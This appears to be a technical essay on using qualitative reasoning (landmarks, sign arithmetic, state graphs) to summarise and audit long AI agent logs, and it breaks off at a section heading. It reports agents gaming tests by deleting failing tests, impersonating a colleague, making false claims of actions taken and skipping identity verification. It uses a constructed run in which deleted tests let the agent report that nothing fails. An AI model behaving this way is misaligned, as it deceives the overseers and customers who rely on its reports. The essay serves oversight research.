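# Qualitative State Abstractions for Auditing AI Agent Trajectories

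## Long agent runs and the idea of describing them qualitatively

An AI agent is a language model working inside a program that lets it act. The model picks a tool, such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and picks again, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The surrounding program, called the harness, logs each step. Qualitative state abstraction is meant to shorten such a log so that a person can check it. It replaces exact numbers with a few ordered categories ("below the warning level and rising") and describes the run as a path through combinations of those categories. The technique comes from qualitative reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that developed through work on physical systems such as tanks, springs and circuits, where engineers often know which way a quantity is moving without knowing its value. It is an open question whether the technique can also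 shorten the log of an agent's run while keeping what an auditor needs.

### What a trajectory contains

An agent's trajectory is the full record of its run, consisting of the messages, the tool calls, the results of those calls and the states they lead to. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write it as the sequence x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂, x₂ and so on, where xₜ is the state of the agent and its surroundings after t actions, aₜ is the next action, and oₜ₊₁ is the result the agent observes. The states are only partly visible. For example, a log contains the command an agent typed and the terminal's output, but a reader has to infer the condition of the disk afterwards.

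Every harness has its own log format. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) converts 345,667 trajectories from 21 public benchmarks to a common format, in which each event is a system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), a message, a passage of the model's reasoning, a tool call or an observation. Benchmark runs in the collection behind *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) average 10 steps on scientific tasks, 28 on software repair and 33 on command-line work, and the longest reach 200. Real working sessions can be far larger. The twelve that Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined in *Parsing the Stream* (2026) totaled 112 megabytes. The text is also messy and wasn't written for human readers, which is why *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) calls systematic manual analysis costly and hard to scale. Wang and colleagues excluded seven traces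 of more than 200,000 characters from their study because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass".

Length is a poor guide to how much there is to check, though. One run that Wang and colleagues analyze lasted 22 minutes and has 201 logged events. The agent worked in a simulated software company, where its task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. An auditor could understand most of what happened from those two events and the long wait that followed.

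### Why the final result is not enough

That run failed, so anyone checking the outcome would have known to investigate. Problems in successful runs are harder to notice, because most benchmarks grade only the outcome. τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telephone companies, gives a run 1 or 0 after comparing the final database and the agent's closing communication with a hand-written answer key. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) describe AgentPex, a tool they built that also grades the steps the agent took. A language model extracts the explicit rules from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions, then checks the log against each family of rules in further calls. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83 percent) contained at least one procedural violation.

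In one of the perfect runs, a customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to find the clashes and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two, and the database recorded the refunds. But the agent never looked up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. Four times, it also broke its instructions by writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message.

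That last offence is the most common in the Claude data, with 449 of 723 recorded instances, and it rarely hurts anyone. The missing confirmation was a step in a plan that AgentPex had drawn up. The 83 percent therefore counts departures from rules and expected procedure, and doesn't measure how often agents take dangerous shortcuts. A language model judged the runs. When Sharma and colleagues had people check 13 of its flags, they agreed with all 13, but that is a small sample from one domain of one benchmark. Some of the rarer findings are more worrying. Another model, o4-mini, changed customers' accounts seven times without first verifying the customer's identity.

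The gap is similar for newer models. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the earlier τ-bench, again with a model as the judge, and found that 27 to 78 percent of the reported successes concealed a violation. Their categories of violation include telling a customer about a policy that does not exist and claiming an action that the agent never took.

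Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, avoided that dependence by planting the faults. He wrote a script that handles help-desk cases correctly in six steps, then altered one step at a time, for instance by issuing a refund without the eligibility check. Four of his six fault types leave the reply to the customer unchanged. A model that read only the request and the reply flagged those faulty runs just as often as the clean runs they came from, because its input was the same. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. Reading every step takes little effort in a six-step run, but in a run of several hundred steps, a summary would have to take over that job.

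One study suggests that the record of a failed run usually contains evidence of the error. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, which a language model had annotated from start to finish. In 72 percent of the runs, something contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those, no agent acted on it.

### A filling tank

Qualitative reasoning began with a similar complaint about descriptions of physical systems. In *A Framework For A Qualitative Physics*, Brown and de Kleer (1984) observed that giving the exact value of every force, velocity and pressure at every instant describes a system completely but gives little insight into how it functions. They proposed giving up numerical precision while keeping the distinctions that matter.

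The standard example is a tank with a tap above it and a hole in it, and de Jong (2004), in *Qualitative simulation and related approaches for the analysis of dynamic systems*, works it through. Water enters at a constant rate i and leaves through a hole of area r. If a is the amount of water in the tank, then

da/dt = i − f(a, r)

where all that anyone knows about f, the outflow, is that it grows with the amount of water and with the size of the hole. Start with an empty tank. Hardly anything flows out yet, so the water rises. As it rises the outflow grows, and the net flow into the tank shrinks. Now either the water reaches the brim or the net flow reaches zero, and nothing in the equation settles which happens first. That leaves three possible behaviors: the tank overflows, or it settles at some level below the brim, or it settles at the very moment it is full. A numerical simulation would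 need a value for every quantity and would return a single curve. The qualitative version needs no values and returns a short list of the things that could happen.

According to Forbus (1996), in *Qualitative Reasoning*, the field goes back to Johan de Kleer's 1977 work on textbook mechanics problems, and interest surged in the mid-1980s, when engineers saw industrial uses for it. In Brown and de Kleer's scheme, a variable is usually plus, minus or zero. Their program, ENVISION, used a description of a device's parts to work out how the device could behave, and they ran it on hundreds of electronic, hydraulic and other devices.

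*Qualitative Process Theory* (Forbus, 1984) organizes qualitative descriptions around processes such as heating and boiling. It describes a quantity by how it compares with others, such as whether water is below its boiling point or has reached it. It also states what Forbus called the relevance principle, which says that the distinctions in a qualitative description must matter to the reasoning at hand. For example, if a pan of water on a stove is somewhere between 70 and 80 degrees Fahrenheit, widening that range to 85 doesn't change the description of what is happening in the pan, but widening it to 220 does, because the water could then be boiling. An auditor could apply the same standard to any summary of an agent's run.

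In *Qualitative simulation*, Benjamin Kuipers (1986) linked qualitative reasoning to ordinary mathematics by defining qualitative behaviors as abstractions of the solutions of differential equations. He also gave an algorithm, QSIM, for deriving them. According to de Jong, QSIM became the most widely used of these methods. Enthusiasm cooled after the early 1990s, when users found that the predictions could be weak and that large systems produced a huge number of them.

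### The abstraction map

To use any of this on an agent, somebody has to write down a rule that turns the concrete into the qualitative. That rule is the abstraction map. It assigns each concrete state of a run to exactly one qualitative state. Its author chooses the variables, say money spent and tests failing, and also the checkpoints, which are the points in the trajectory at which to read those variables off. (Engineers also use "checkpoint" for a saved copy of a system that they can restore. Here it means only a reading.)

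Write s for the concrete state at a checkpoint and v₁, …, vₘ for the variables. The map is then

α(s) = ((p₁, d₁), …, (pₘ, dₘ))

where pⱼ is the place of variable vⱼ among its landmarks and dⱼ is its direction of change: rising, steady or falling. A landmark is a named value at which something important changes, such as zero or a spending cap. Arithmetic on signs works with plus, zero and minus in place of numbers, and sometimes has to return "unknown". A state graph has a node for each qualitative state and an arrow for each move from one to another, so that a run becomes a path through it.

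The map for the tank is well founded because a theorem of QSIM, which de Jong reports, guarantees that any set of sufficiently smooth functions of time has exactly one qualitative description. Agent runs aren't smooth in this way, since a count of failing tests can jump from 4 to 0 without passing through 3. A single snapshot of a run also has no direction, so the state s has to include the previous reading as well as the current one, and the direction comes from comparing the two. At the first checkpoint there is no previous reading, so the direction stays blank. Without the theorem's guarantee, whoever writes the map has to make sure that it gives each state exactly one description.

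A qualitative description fits many concrete runs, whether of a tank or an agent. All of the compression comes from this, but it is also dangerous because the auditor cannot distinguish between two runs with the same description, however else they differ.

### A constructed example

The run below is hypothetical. An agent must repair a software project in which 12 of 300 automated tests fail. It may spend at most 50 dollars on computing, and a warning goes off at 40. The run has seven checkpoints.

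| Step | Failing tests | Total tests | Spend (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 300 | 0 |
| 40 | 12 | 300 | 6 |
| 90 | 9 | 300 | 14 |
| 150 | 9 | 300 | 22 |
| 210 | 4 | 300 | 31 |
| 260 | 0 | 296 | 41 |
| 300 | 0 | 296 | 44 |

Between steps 210 and 260, the agent deleted the four tests that still failed. At the end, it can truthfully report that no test fails and that it stayed under the cap. Subtracting the failing tests from the total shows that 288 tests passed at the start, 296 at step 210, and still 296 at step 300, so the last 90 steps added no working test. Spending also crossed the warning level in the stretch where the tests disappeared, but the readings do not show which happened first or whether the two are related.

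Real coding agents do this kind of thing. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists changes to tests, skip markers and expected outputs among the recorded ways agents game software tasks. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents asked to repair a rule violation sometimes removed the whole feature. When a check for deletions was added, they mostly rewrote the code instead, though in one case the agent emptied the file and left it in place, which the check did not cover. Passing test results can also mislead when the agent has not altered the tests. On the 30 programming tasks in *SpecBench* (2026), every model could pass all the visible tests, but models did worse on hidden tests, and the gap widened as the tasks became more complex.

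*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) prints the log of an ordinary repair, in which the failing tests go from 16 to 3, to 1, to 0, while the passing tests go from 77 to 90, to 92, to 93. The total stays at 93 throughout. A map that uses only the number of failing tests gives this run and the constructed one the same ending, with some failures falling to none, even though the two runs differ in their totals.

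For an auditor to notice the deletion, the summary has to include the total number of tests as a variable, and the map has to show a drop from 300 to 296 as a change. There has to be a checkpoint before the deletion and another after it. The summary also has to show the drop in failures and the drop in tests together, because fewer failures alone are good news and a smaller test suite alone may be routine tidying. It would also help if the counts came from the test program's output rather than the agent's account of it. Somebody has to decide nearly all of this before the run starts, without knowing what the agent will do.

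### How far anyone has tried this

As of December 2026, no published system seems to apply the whole toolkit (landmarks, sign arithmetic and graphs of possible states) to the runs of language-model agents. *MechReasoner* (2026) combines classical qualitative physics with language models, but it does so to test how well the models reason about physical mechanisms.

The closest existing methods use parts of the idea. *ATLAS* (2026) has a language model label the actions and observations in agents' logs, then learns a state machine from the labels. It reports that no earlier approach had combined these two steps. Its main example is penetration testing, where agents look for weaknesses in a computer system by attacking it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reduce a growing log to a compact state for a human observer to watch, although their experiments used a language model in place of the human. The measurements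 on agents therefore come from methods that share only some parts of the qualitative method, whose guarantees are theorems about physical systems.

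## Landmarks: choosing the values and events that matter

A summary built from qualitative states can show only that a quantity passed a landmark or changed direction. Much of what an auditor sees therefore depends on a short list of values chosen as landmarks. Forbus justified keeping such a list on the grounds that physical processes usually start and stop when the ordering between two quantities changes. In an agent's run, the ordering changes in this way when spending reaches a cap.

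### Quantity spaces

A variable's quantity space is its list of landmarks. Kuipers requires this list to be finite and totally ordered, so one of any two landmarks is larger than the other. A variable's qualitative magnitude is either a landmark or the open interval between two neighboring landmarks. With landmarks at freezing and boiling, water at 70 degrees Fahrenheit and water at 200 have the same qualitative magnitude, (32, 212). A landmark doesn't need a numerical value. In Kuipers's model of two connected tanks, the capacity of the first is a symbol, AMAX, somewhere between zero and infinity, and the simulation uses only its place in the order.

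The constructed run from the previous section has three variables, none of which can be negative. Suppose its abstraction map uses the landmarks below.

| Variable | Landmarks | Possible magnitudes | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing tests | 0, 12 | 0; between 0 and 12; 12; above 12 | 4 |
| Total tests | 300 | below 300; 300; above 300 | 3 |
| Spend (dollars) | 0, 40, 50 | 0; between 0 and 40; 40; between 40 and 50; 50; above 50 | 6 |

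That makes 4 × 3 × 6 = 72 combinations of magnitudes, and the run visits four of them. It starts with 12 failures, 300 tests and no spending. At step 40 it has spent some money and repaired nothing. From step 90 to step 210 there are fewer than 12 failures, still 300 tests, and spending below the warning level. At step 260 there are no failures, fewer than 300 tests, and spending between the warning and the cap, and the run stays there until it ends. Adding a direction of change for each variable would multiply the number of combinations by 27, to 1,944.

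### Landmarks that appear during the run

Kuipers defined landmarks more strictly than this example does, requiring them at zero, at the variable's first and last values, and wherever the variable stops rising or falling. By that rule, the final test count of 296 and the final spend of 44 dollars should also be landmarks, but nobody could have listed them before the run.

QSIM, his simulation program, avoids this by creating landmarks during the simulation. Whenever a variable stops changing between two known landmarks, the program names that value and inserts it into the quantity space. For a ball thrown upward, the maximum height becomes a landmark when the velocity reaches zero.

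Kuipers (1985), in *The Limits of Qualitative Simulation*, argued that a program without this ability cannot tell whether an oscillation is growing, stable or shrinking. Suppose a weight bouncing on a spring starts at its peak velocity, so its velocity is positive and momentarily steady. One full cycle later, the velocity is again positive and steady. If zero is the only landmark, the two descriptions are identical, so the program treats the motion as a repeating cycle even if the peaks differ. If the program names the first peak as a landmark, it can check whether the next one is lower, equal or higher. Kuipers pointed to a published analysis that described a spring with friction as a plain cycle, although its motion dies down.

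An agent can produce the same pattern. Suppose that in a different run the agent alternately repairs and breaks the software, and the number of failing tests peaks at 20, then 26, then 35. With landmarks only at 0 and 12, all three peaks are described as "above 12". Adding landmarks at the first two peaks, 20 and 26, shows that each peak is higher than the one before.

Creating landmarks from a finished log is easy because the log already contains the peaks. The earlier states then need revising, since the old "above 12" is now split into five magnitudes. Runs with different peaks also get different quantity spaces, which makes the runs harder to compare.

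### Written limits, starting values and learned values

The easiest landmarks to find are the ones somebody has already written down. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) divides a deployed agent into its model, prompt, policy and procedure documents, tools, permissions and environment. A spending cap could be in the prompt, a policy document or the permissions, and its location can affect whether it is enforced. If the harness stops the agent at 50 dollars, "above 50" can't occur, and the 72 combinations shrink to 60. This is similar to Kuipers's tank model, where the first tank reaching AMAX with the water still rising triggers a switch to another model, in which the tank overflows. If the cap is only a sentence in the prompt, the agent can exceed it, and "above 50" is the magnitude an auditor most needs to see. *Organising Trajectory Evidence* also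 separates the tool calls an agent proposes from those the system executes, so the map's author has to decide which count as spending.

No policy document would mention the landmark of 300 tests. It comes from the starting state, and it matters because of what the auditor wants to find out. *Significant Distinctions Only* (Struss and Sachenbacher, 1999) presents an algorithm that finds landmarks by working backward from the distinctions a task needs. In its example, a sensor reports the position of a car's accelerator pedal to the engine controller in two ways, as a varying voltage and as the on-or-off signal of an idle switch, so that the controller can check one signal against the other. A stock model of the sensor that distinguishes only ground voltage, battery voltage and "between" can't support this check, because it lacks the voltage at which the switch should flip. The algorithm starts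 from the distinction between the switch's two outputs. These depend on the switch's state, which depends on the pedal's position. The position at which the switch flips corresponds to a particular voltage, which becomes a landmark.

The same reasoning makes 300 a landmark for the total number of tests. An auditor wants to know whether the number of tests passing at the end matches the 300 the agent was given. The number passing is the total minus the number failing, so when no test fails, 300 pass only if the total is 300.

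This landmark may not be enough while some tests still fail. With 304 tests, for example, four failures and five failures give the same qualitative magnitudes. Struss and Sachenbacher found a more general form of the difficulty. Suppose c = a × b, where a and b can be any real numbers, and the task depends on whether c is below, at or above 1. Then no two values of a can share a category. For any two positive values, for example, some b makes one product exactly 1 and the other greater than 1. If a and b are given only as whole-number intervals, the landmarks −1, 0 and 1 are sufficient. How coarse a map can be therefore depends partly on how precise the original readings were.

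A program can also learn landmarks from experience. In *Autonomous Learning of High-Level States and Actions in Continuous Environments*, Mugan and Kuipers built a learner called QLAP for a simulated robot that sits at a table with a block. They warned that people who choose an abstraction before they understand a domain are likely to discard distinctions they need. QLAP therefore starts with almost no landmarks and looks for pairs of events where one tends to occur soon after the other.

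QLAP adds landmarks in two ways. When a prediction works only some of the time, QLAP searches the last 200 occasions on which it applied for a value that separates the successes from the failures. When no earlier event is known to predict an event, QLAP compares each variable's values just before the event with its usual values. If one narrow range of values is more than 30 percentage points more common before the event than usual, that range becomes a landmark. The robot can learn in this way that a distance of zero between two objects matters, because one of them then starts to move.

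Mugan and Kuipers described an earlier version in *Continuous-Domain Reinforcement Learning Using a Learned Qualitative State Representation*. The simulated arm didn't move until the motor force reached 300, and the robot discovered that value itself. After almost five hours of simulated experience, five such robots could hit the block in a requested direction about as reliably as five learners that the researchers had built by hand for that one task.

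These results come from a robot arm, and QLAP keeps a landmark because it improves a prediction. An auditor also cares about values that don't yet improve any prediction. If no run has ever reached the spending cap, for example, no event in the data reveals it, so someone still has to copy it from the policy.

### Events that must happen

Some of an auditor's questions are about whether something happened at all. Research on automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, uses the word "landmark" in its own way for this. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) considers a task with a set of possible actions, a set I of facts that are true at the start, and a set G of facts that must be true at the end. A fact L is an event landmark if it is true at some point during every successful plan. Formally, for every sequence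 of actions a₁, …, aₙ that leads from I to G, L must be true after the first i actions for some i from 0 to n.

Their paper also puts these facts in order. A necessary order from L to L′ means L is always true immediately before L′ is. For example, a robot hand can't be holding a block unless the top of that block was clear the moment before. A reasonable order avoids wasted work. To build a tower with A on B and B on C, it is reasonable to put B on C first, because an agent that puts A on B first will have to take A off again.

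Both kinds of order apply to the software repair. The fact "the test results are current" becomes true when the agent runs the full suite and false when it makes any edit. Suppose the agent succeeds only if it hands in repaired code with current results. Then there is a necessary order from current results to handing in. There is also a reasonable order from editing to testing, because an agent that tests first and edits afterwards must test again. The event landmark is that the agent ran the full test suite after its last edit.

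If this is a landmark, a run without it did not succeed, whatever the agent reported, though a run that contains it may still have failed. The agent in the constructed run could delete four tests and then run the rest, so the check has to specify the 300 original tests.

It is harder for a planner than for an auditor to identify the last time something happens. Hoffmann and colleagues order only the first time each fact becomes true, because it seemed very hard to them to predict how often a fact would be needed. By their test, a run that edits, tests, edits again and hands in the result satisfies the requirement to test before handing in. An auditor with a finished log can find the last edit and check what came after it. According to *The LAMA Planner* (2014), other researchers have handled facts that a plan must achieve, undo and achieve again. They have also handled disjunctive landmarks,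 where at least one of several facts must hold (for example, a support agent might have to verify a customer by email or by telephone).

Computing event landmarks requires a formal model of the task, with the conditions and effects of every action. Even with such a model, deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known, so planners use approximations. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) shows that such models can exist for language-model agents. It compares every action with a hidden planning model, and in one setting an action that the model does not allow ends the run. Counting the event landmarks reached could help distinguish any runs that failed on a single violated condition from any that never came near the goal. But no published system seems to check agents' logs against event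 landmarks, and ordinary deployments rarely come with a planning model. Without one, someone has to judge which events every success must include, and a legitimate shortcut can prove that judgment wrong.

### Too few landmarks, or too many

If the map's author leaves out the landmark at 300 tests, the total number of tests has only one possible magnitude, and the 72 combinations fall to 24. The constructed run still passes through four of them. It ends with no failures and with spending between the warning and the cap, the same final state as an honest run that repaired all 12 tests for the same money. The auditor could still detect the deletion from the direction of change, because the total is "falling" at step 260. By step 300 it is "steady" again, and the final state has no trace of the deletion.

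Adding landmarks as a precaution increases the number of possible combinations. Another spending landmark, at 25 dollars, adds two magnitudes (25 itself and a second interval) and raises the number of combinations from 72 to 96. In general, a variable with k landmarks has 2k + 1 magnitudes, or 2k if it can't go below the lowest landmark. Ten variables with two landmarks each can have 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million.

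This matters less for a single recorded run, because a run with seven checkpoints can visit at most seven states, so its summary is never longer than the list of checkpoints. It becomes a larger problem when somebody compares many runs or works out everything an agent might do. With the landmark at 25 dollars, two runs that made the same repairs follow different paths if one crossed the landmark before its first repair and the other crossed it afterwards. Kuipers describes this problem in simulation, where the order of unrelated events adds branches that don't interest the modeler. *Task-dependent qualitative domain abstraction* (2005) states the aim as finding the coarsest categories that keep every distinction the task needs. For an agent's run, the auditor therefore needs to decide which questions to ask before choosing landmarks.

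### Variables with no natural order

Email recipients have no order, so a recipient variable has no landmarks. Struss and Sachenbacher use landmarks only where a variable's values have a total order. For other variables they use a partition, which divides the values into groups so that each value belongs to exactly one. Mugan and Kuipers likewise treat unordered variables as a separate type. An auditor could sort recipients, by hand or with a language model's labels, into people the task names, other colleagues and outsiders. A move from one group to another is still a visible change, but "rising" and "between" have no meaning for these groups.

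Choosing how to group values takes as much care as choosing a landmark. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" sent its question for the real Turner to somebody else. Grouping recipients by account number would put that message under "wrong person". Grouping them by display name would do the same, but it would also count a message the agent sent to itself as sent to Turner.

Only some permissions can be ranked against each other. The right to change a file is greater than the right to read it, but the right to read customer records is neither greater nor less than the right to edit code. Kuipers notes that Forbus's quantity spaces needed only a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. A partial order would suit permissions better than a single scale.

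Often the simplest solution is to count events. For example, the number of messages sent outside the company has an obvious landmark at zero, and the first such message moves the run into a new state. The count doesn't record who received the message, so the auditor would have to look up the recipient in the log.

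## Signs: reasoning about change without numbers

In a qualitative state, landmarks record where a quantity stands, and a sign records whether it is rising (plus), steady (zero) or falling (minus). Arithmetic on these signs is simple but sometimes gives no answer. In the constructed run, this happens at the checkpoint where the agent's deleted tests first show up.

### The sign tables

*MINIMA* (Williams, 1988) describes a program that does algebra with signs. Its addition and multiplication tables use a question mark for a sign that could be anything.

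| Addition | + | 0 | − | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | + | ? | ? |
| **0** | + | 0 | − | ? |
| **−** | ? | − | − | ? |
| **?** | ? | ? | ? | ? |

| Multiplication | + | 0 | − | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | 0 | − | ? |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **−** | − | 0 | + | ? |
| **?** | ? | 0 | ? | ? |

Two positive numbers always have a positive sum. The sum of a positive and a negative number can be positive, negative or zero, depending on which has the larger magnitude. In multiplication, the signs of two numbers always determine the sign of the product. Subtracting a number is the same as adding its opposite, so the sign of a positive number minus another positive number is unknown.

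An unknown also spreads, since any sum that contains one is itself unknown. Forbus sees some value in this, because an ambiguous result can prompt a person to gather more information. An auditor could use a question mark in a summary to decide where to open the log.

### Direction of change in a log

Kuipers defines direction of change as the sign of a derivative, and a log has no derivatives. The textbook chapter *Quantities and Measurements* has a version that fits better. It compares two situations and takes the sign of the difference between them. For a variable v at checkpoint k, the direction is

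dₖ = sign(vₖ − vₖ₋₁)

The direction at the first checkpoint could stay blank, but counting it as steady gives every state the same form. With this rule, the constructed run looks like this:

| Step | State | Failing tests | Total tests | Spend (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | q0 | 12, steady | 300, steady | 0, steady |
| 40 | q1 | 12, steady | 300, steady | between 0 and 40, rising |
| 90 | q2 | between 0 and 12, falling | 300, steady | between 0 and 40, rising |
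| 150 | q3 | between 0 and 12, steady | 300, steady | between 0 and 40, rising |
| 210 | q2 | between 0 and 12, falling | 300, steady | between 0 and 40, rising |
| 260 | q4 | 0, falling | below 300, falling | between 40 and 50, rising |
| 300 | q5 | 0, steady | below 300, steady | between 40 and 50, rising |

The run visits six of the 1,944 possible states, in the order q0, q1, q2, q3, q2, q4, q5. Magnitudes alone distinguished only four states. Adding the directions of change separates the stall at step 150 from the repairs before and after it. It also separates the checkpoint where the tests disappear from the quiet stretch that follows.

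A difference from the previous checkpoint shows how the run got to a state, while a derivative also shows where a quantity is going. In Kuipers's simulation, a quantity that is at zero and falling must be below zero next. In the log, however, the number of failing tests is "0, falling" at step 260 because it has just dropped to zero, and it is still zero at the next checkpoint. Kuipers's rules about which states can follow each other therefore can't be applied to a log unchanged.

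### Spacing and noise

Kuipers places a time-point wherever a variable reaches or leaves a landmark or stops changing, and he proves that the qualitative state is constant between neighboring time-points. In a log, however, the state can change between neighboring checkpoints. If an agent gives itself administrator access just after one checkpoint and gives it up just before the next, its access level is steady at both.

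Wide spacing can also merge a good stretch with a bad one. If the constructed run had checkpoints only at steps 0, 150 and 300, the number of passing tests would rise both times, from 288 to 291 to 296, although the last 90 steps added none. If checkpoints are too close together, some fall between test runs and repeat the old count of failing tests, so "steady" means only that the tests have not been rerun. It would be safer to read the test counts after each test run and the permissions after each change to them.

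Uneven spacing between checkpoints matters more for rates. Total spending grew by 8 dollars between steps 40 and 90, and by another 8 between steps 90 and 150. Spending per checkpoint was steady, but spending per step fell because the second interval was ten steps longer.

Noise also produces false directions. Some tests pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code, and a count that alternates between 4 and 5 makes the summary switch back and forth between states. A tolerance can help. In *Qualitative, semiqualitative and interval algebras, and their application to engineering problems*, Parsons and Dohnal let a value overshoot the edge of its interval, usually by about 5 percent of the width of the next interval, before they reclassify it. With landmarks at 40 and 50 dollars, the tolerance is 50 cents, so a spend of 40.40 would still count as below the warning level. This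 may be acceptable for a warning but would be a bad way to enforce a hard cap.

Tolerances on changes can hide a slow drift. If the map ignores changes of less than 2 dollars, an agent that spends 1.50 dollars between every two checkpoints will always look steady. The open issues Forbus lists for methods that ignore small quantities include when many small effects add up to a significant one. In a log, the map can avoid the problem by comparing each reading with the last one that counted as a change. Parsons and Dohnal's examples come from chemical and biological engineering. No published study seems to measure how often noise reverses a direction in agents' logs.

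### Constraints between variables

A constraint specifies how variables are related, and therefore which directions of change can occur together. *Causes of Ineradicable Spurious Predictions in Qualitative Simulation* (Yılmaz and Say, 2006) lists seven basic types in QSIM. One type requires only that a variable is constant, and another only that one variable is the negative of another. The other five are below, with examples from agents' runs.

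| Constraint | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | X + Y = Z | failing tests + passing tests = total tests |
| Product | X × Y = Z | number of calls × average price per call = spend |
| Derivative | Y is the rate of change of X | X is spend, Y is spending per step |
| M+ | X = f(Y), where f always increases | cost and amount of text processed, at a fixed price |
| M− | X = f(Y), where f always decreases | money left and money spent, under a fixed cap |

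The two monotonic relations, M+ and M−, are useful when nobody knows the exact formula relating two variables. Kuipers requires the slope of the function f that relates them to be positive for M+ and negative for M−, except perhaps at the ends of its range. Two variables linked by M+ therefore rise, fall and stand still together, but neither has to keep rising.

*Quantities and Measurements* uses a spring scale to show how constraints work in a chain. Two blocks, A and B, sit on the pan. If A gets heavier and B doesn't change, their combined weight rises. The spring must then push back harder, so it compresses more and the pan sits lower. We can infer this without knowing the blocks' weights or the spring's stiffness. But if B got lighter at the same time, we couldn't tell whether the combined weight rose, fell or stayed the same, or which way the pan moved, if at all.

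M+ is a strong claim about an agent because it means that one variable depends on the other alone. If a harness switches to a cheaper model halfway through a run, cost can fall while the amount of text rises. Forbus's qualitative proportionality is a weaker relation, in which one quantity increases with another but may also depend on other things. It is probably safer for most relations in an agent's run.

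Constraints can also expose mistakes in a log. If the number of failing tests falls and the total stays the same, the number of passing tests must rise. If the log shows no change in passing tests, either there is a counting error or the sum omits some tests, such as those the agent marked to be skipped.

### The number of passing tests

The number of passing tests in the constructed run is the total minus the failures, so an auditor might try to infer its direction of change from theirs. This works at six of the seven checkpoints. At steps 90 and 210, for example, the total is steady and failures fall, so passing tests must rise, since zero take away minus is plus. But between steps 210 and 260 both the total and the failures fall, and minus take away minus is unknown. The true change is zero, because 296 tests pass at both checkpoints.

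Recording passing tests as a variable of its own removes the doubt. The map subtracts one count of 296 from the other and only then takes the sign. State q4 now shows failures falling to zero, the total falling, and passing tests steady. The failures disappeared without any increase in the number of working tests. (Strictly, the counts show only that there was no net gain, because an agent could repair one test and delete a working one.)

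Williams uses two liquid levels, at heights 8 and 7, to show that taking signs before subtracting can lose information. Subtracting 7 from 8 and then taking the sign gives plus, but taking the signs first means subtracting a plus from a plus, and the sign of the result is unknown. The order makes no difference for products. He concluded that the usual approaches "over-abstract" by turning every number into a sign too early. Parsons and Dohnal also object that qualitative models discard precise values even when they are available. An agent's log often contains exact counts and prices, so whoever writes the map should calculate sums and differences before converting anything to signs.

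The extra variable adds little complexity. Its three directions raise the number of combinations from 1,944 to 5,832, but the sum constraint allows only 2,808 of them, and the run still visits six. The sum constraint can't replace the total, however. At step 260, failures fall while passing tests stay steady, which implies that the total fell. But at steps 90 and 210, failures fall and passing tests rise, so an auditor who didn't track the total couldn't tell which way it moved or rule out deletions.

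Landmarks can sometimes settle a question that directions leave open. Kuipers lets a constraint carry sets of landmark values that are known to satisfy it, such as 0 failing + 300 passing = 300 total. Subtracting this from the general sum gives

(failing − 0) + (passing − 300) = (total − 300)

At the end of the run, the first term is zero and the right-hand side is negative. The middle term must then be negative, so fewer than 300 tests pass. The auditor can conclude this without knowing how many tests pass.

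### Equal formulas with different answers

In ordinary algebra, rewriting a formula correctly never changes its answer. Struss (1987) reported in *Mathematical Aspects of Qualitative Reasoning* that it can change the answer in several qualitative methods, including QSIM.

Yılmaz and Say describe a later example of his, the equation A + Z = A. Subtracting A from both sides shows that Z is zero. But suppose a program is given only that A is positive. If Z is positive, the sum is positive, which matches the right-hand side. If Z is negative, the sign of the sum is unknown and could be positive, so the program has to accept that too. It can't rule out any value of Z, because it treats the two A's as separate quantities with the same sign. Subtracting A doesn't help, because a positive minus a positive has an unknown sign.

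An auditor could run into this when reconciling accounts. Let A be the spending recorded in the log and Z the unexplained spending, so the provider's bill is A + Z. If the bill equals A, then Z is zero. From signs alone, the auditor knows only that the bill and A are both positive, which doesn't determine Z.

Changes in products have a similar weakness. Write ΔP for the change in P between two checkpoints. *Quantities and Measurements* works out the direction of P × Q from

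P·ΔQ + Q·ΔP + ΔP·ΔQ

where P and Q have their earlier values. The rule for derivatives has no third term. Suppose that the number of calls and the average price per call both fall but stay above zero. The first two terms are negative and the third is positive, so the direction of the cost is unknown. But the same change also equals P′·ΔQ + Q·ΔP, where P′ is the later value of P. Both of these terms are negative, so the cost fell.

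The result can even depend on which terms the program adds first. Struss traced this to the way addition works when there are landmarks other than zero. Suppose the landmarks are −10, 0 and 10 dollars, and an agent makes two payments, each between 0 and 10 dollars, and receives a refund of 10. If the program adds the payments first, their sum is less than 20 dollars, but there is no landmark at 20, so the program records the sum as "above 0". Subtracting the refund then gives a net spend "above −10", with no upper limit. If the program instead subtracts the refund from one payment first, it gets a value between −10 and 0, and adding the other payment gives a net spend between −10 and 10.

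Struss traced the problem to how these methods treat each equation or constraint separately. Rewriting a formula so that each variable appears only once can help, as can attaching numerical intervals to the landmarks.

### Which agent quantities suit signs

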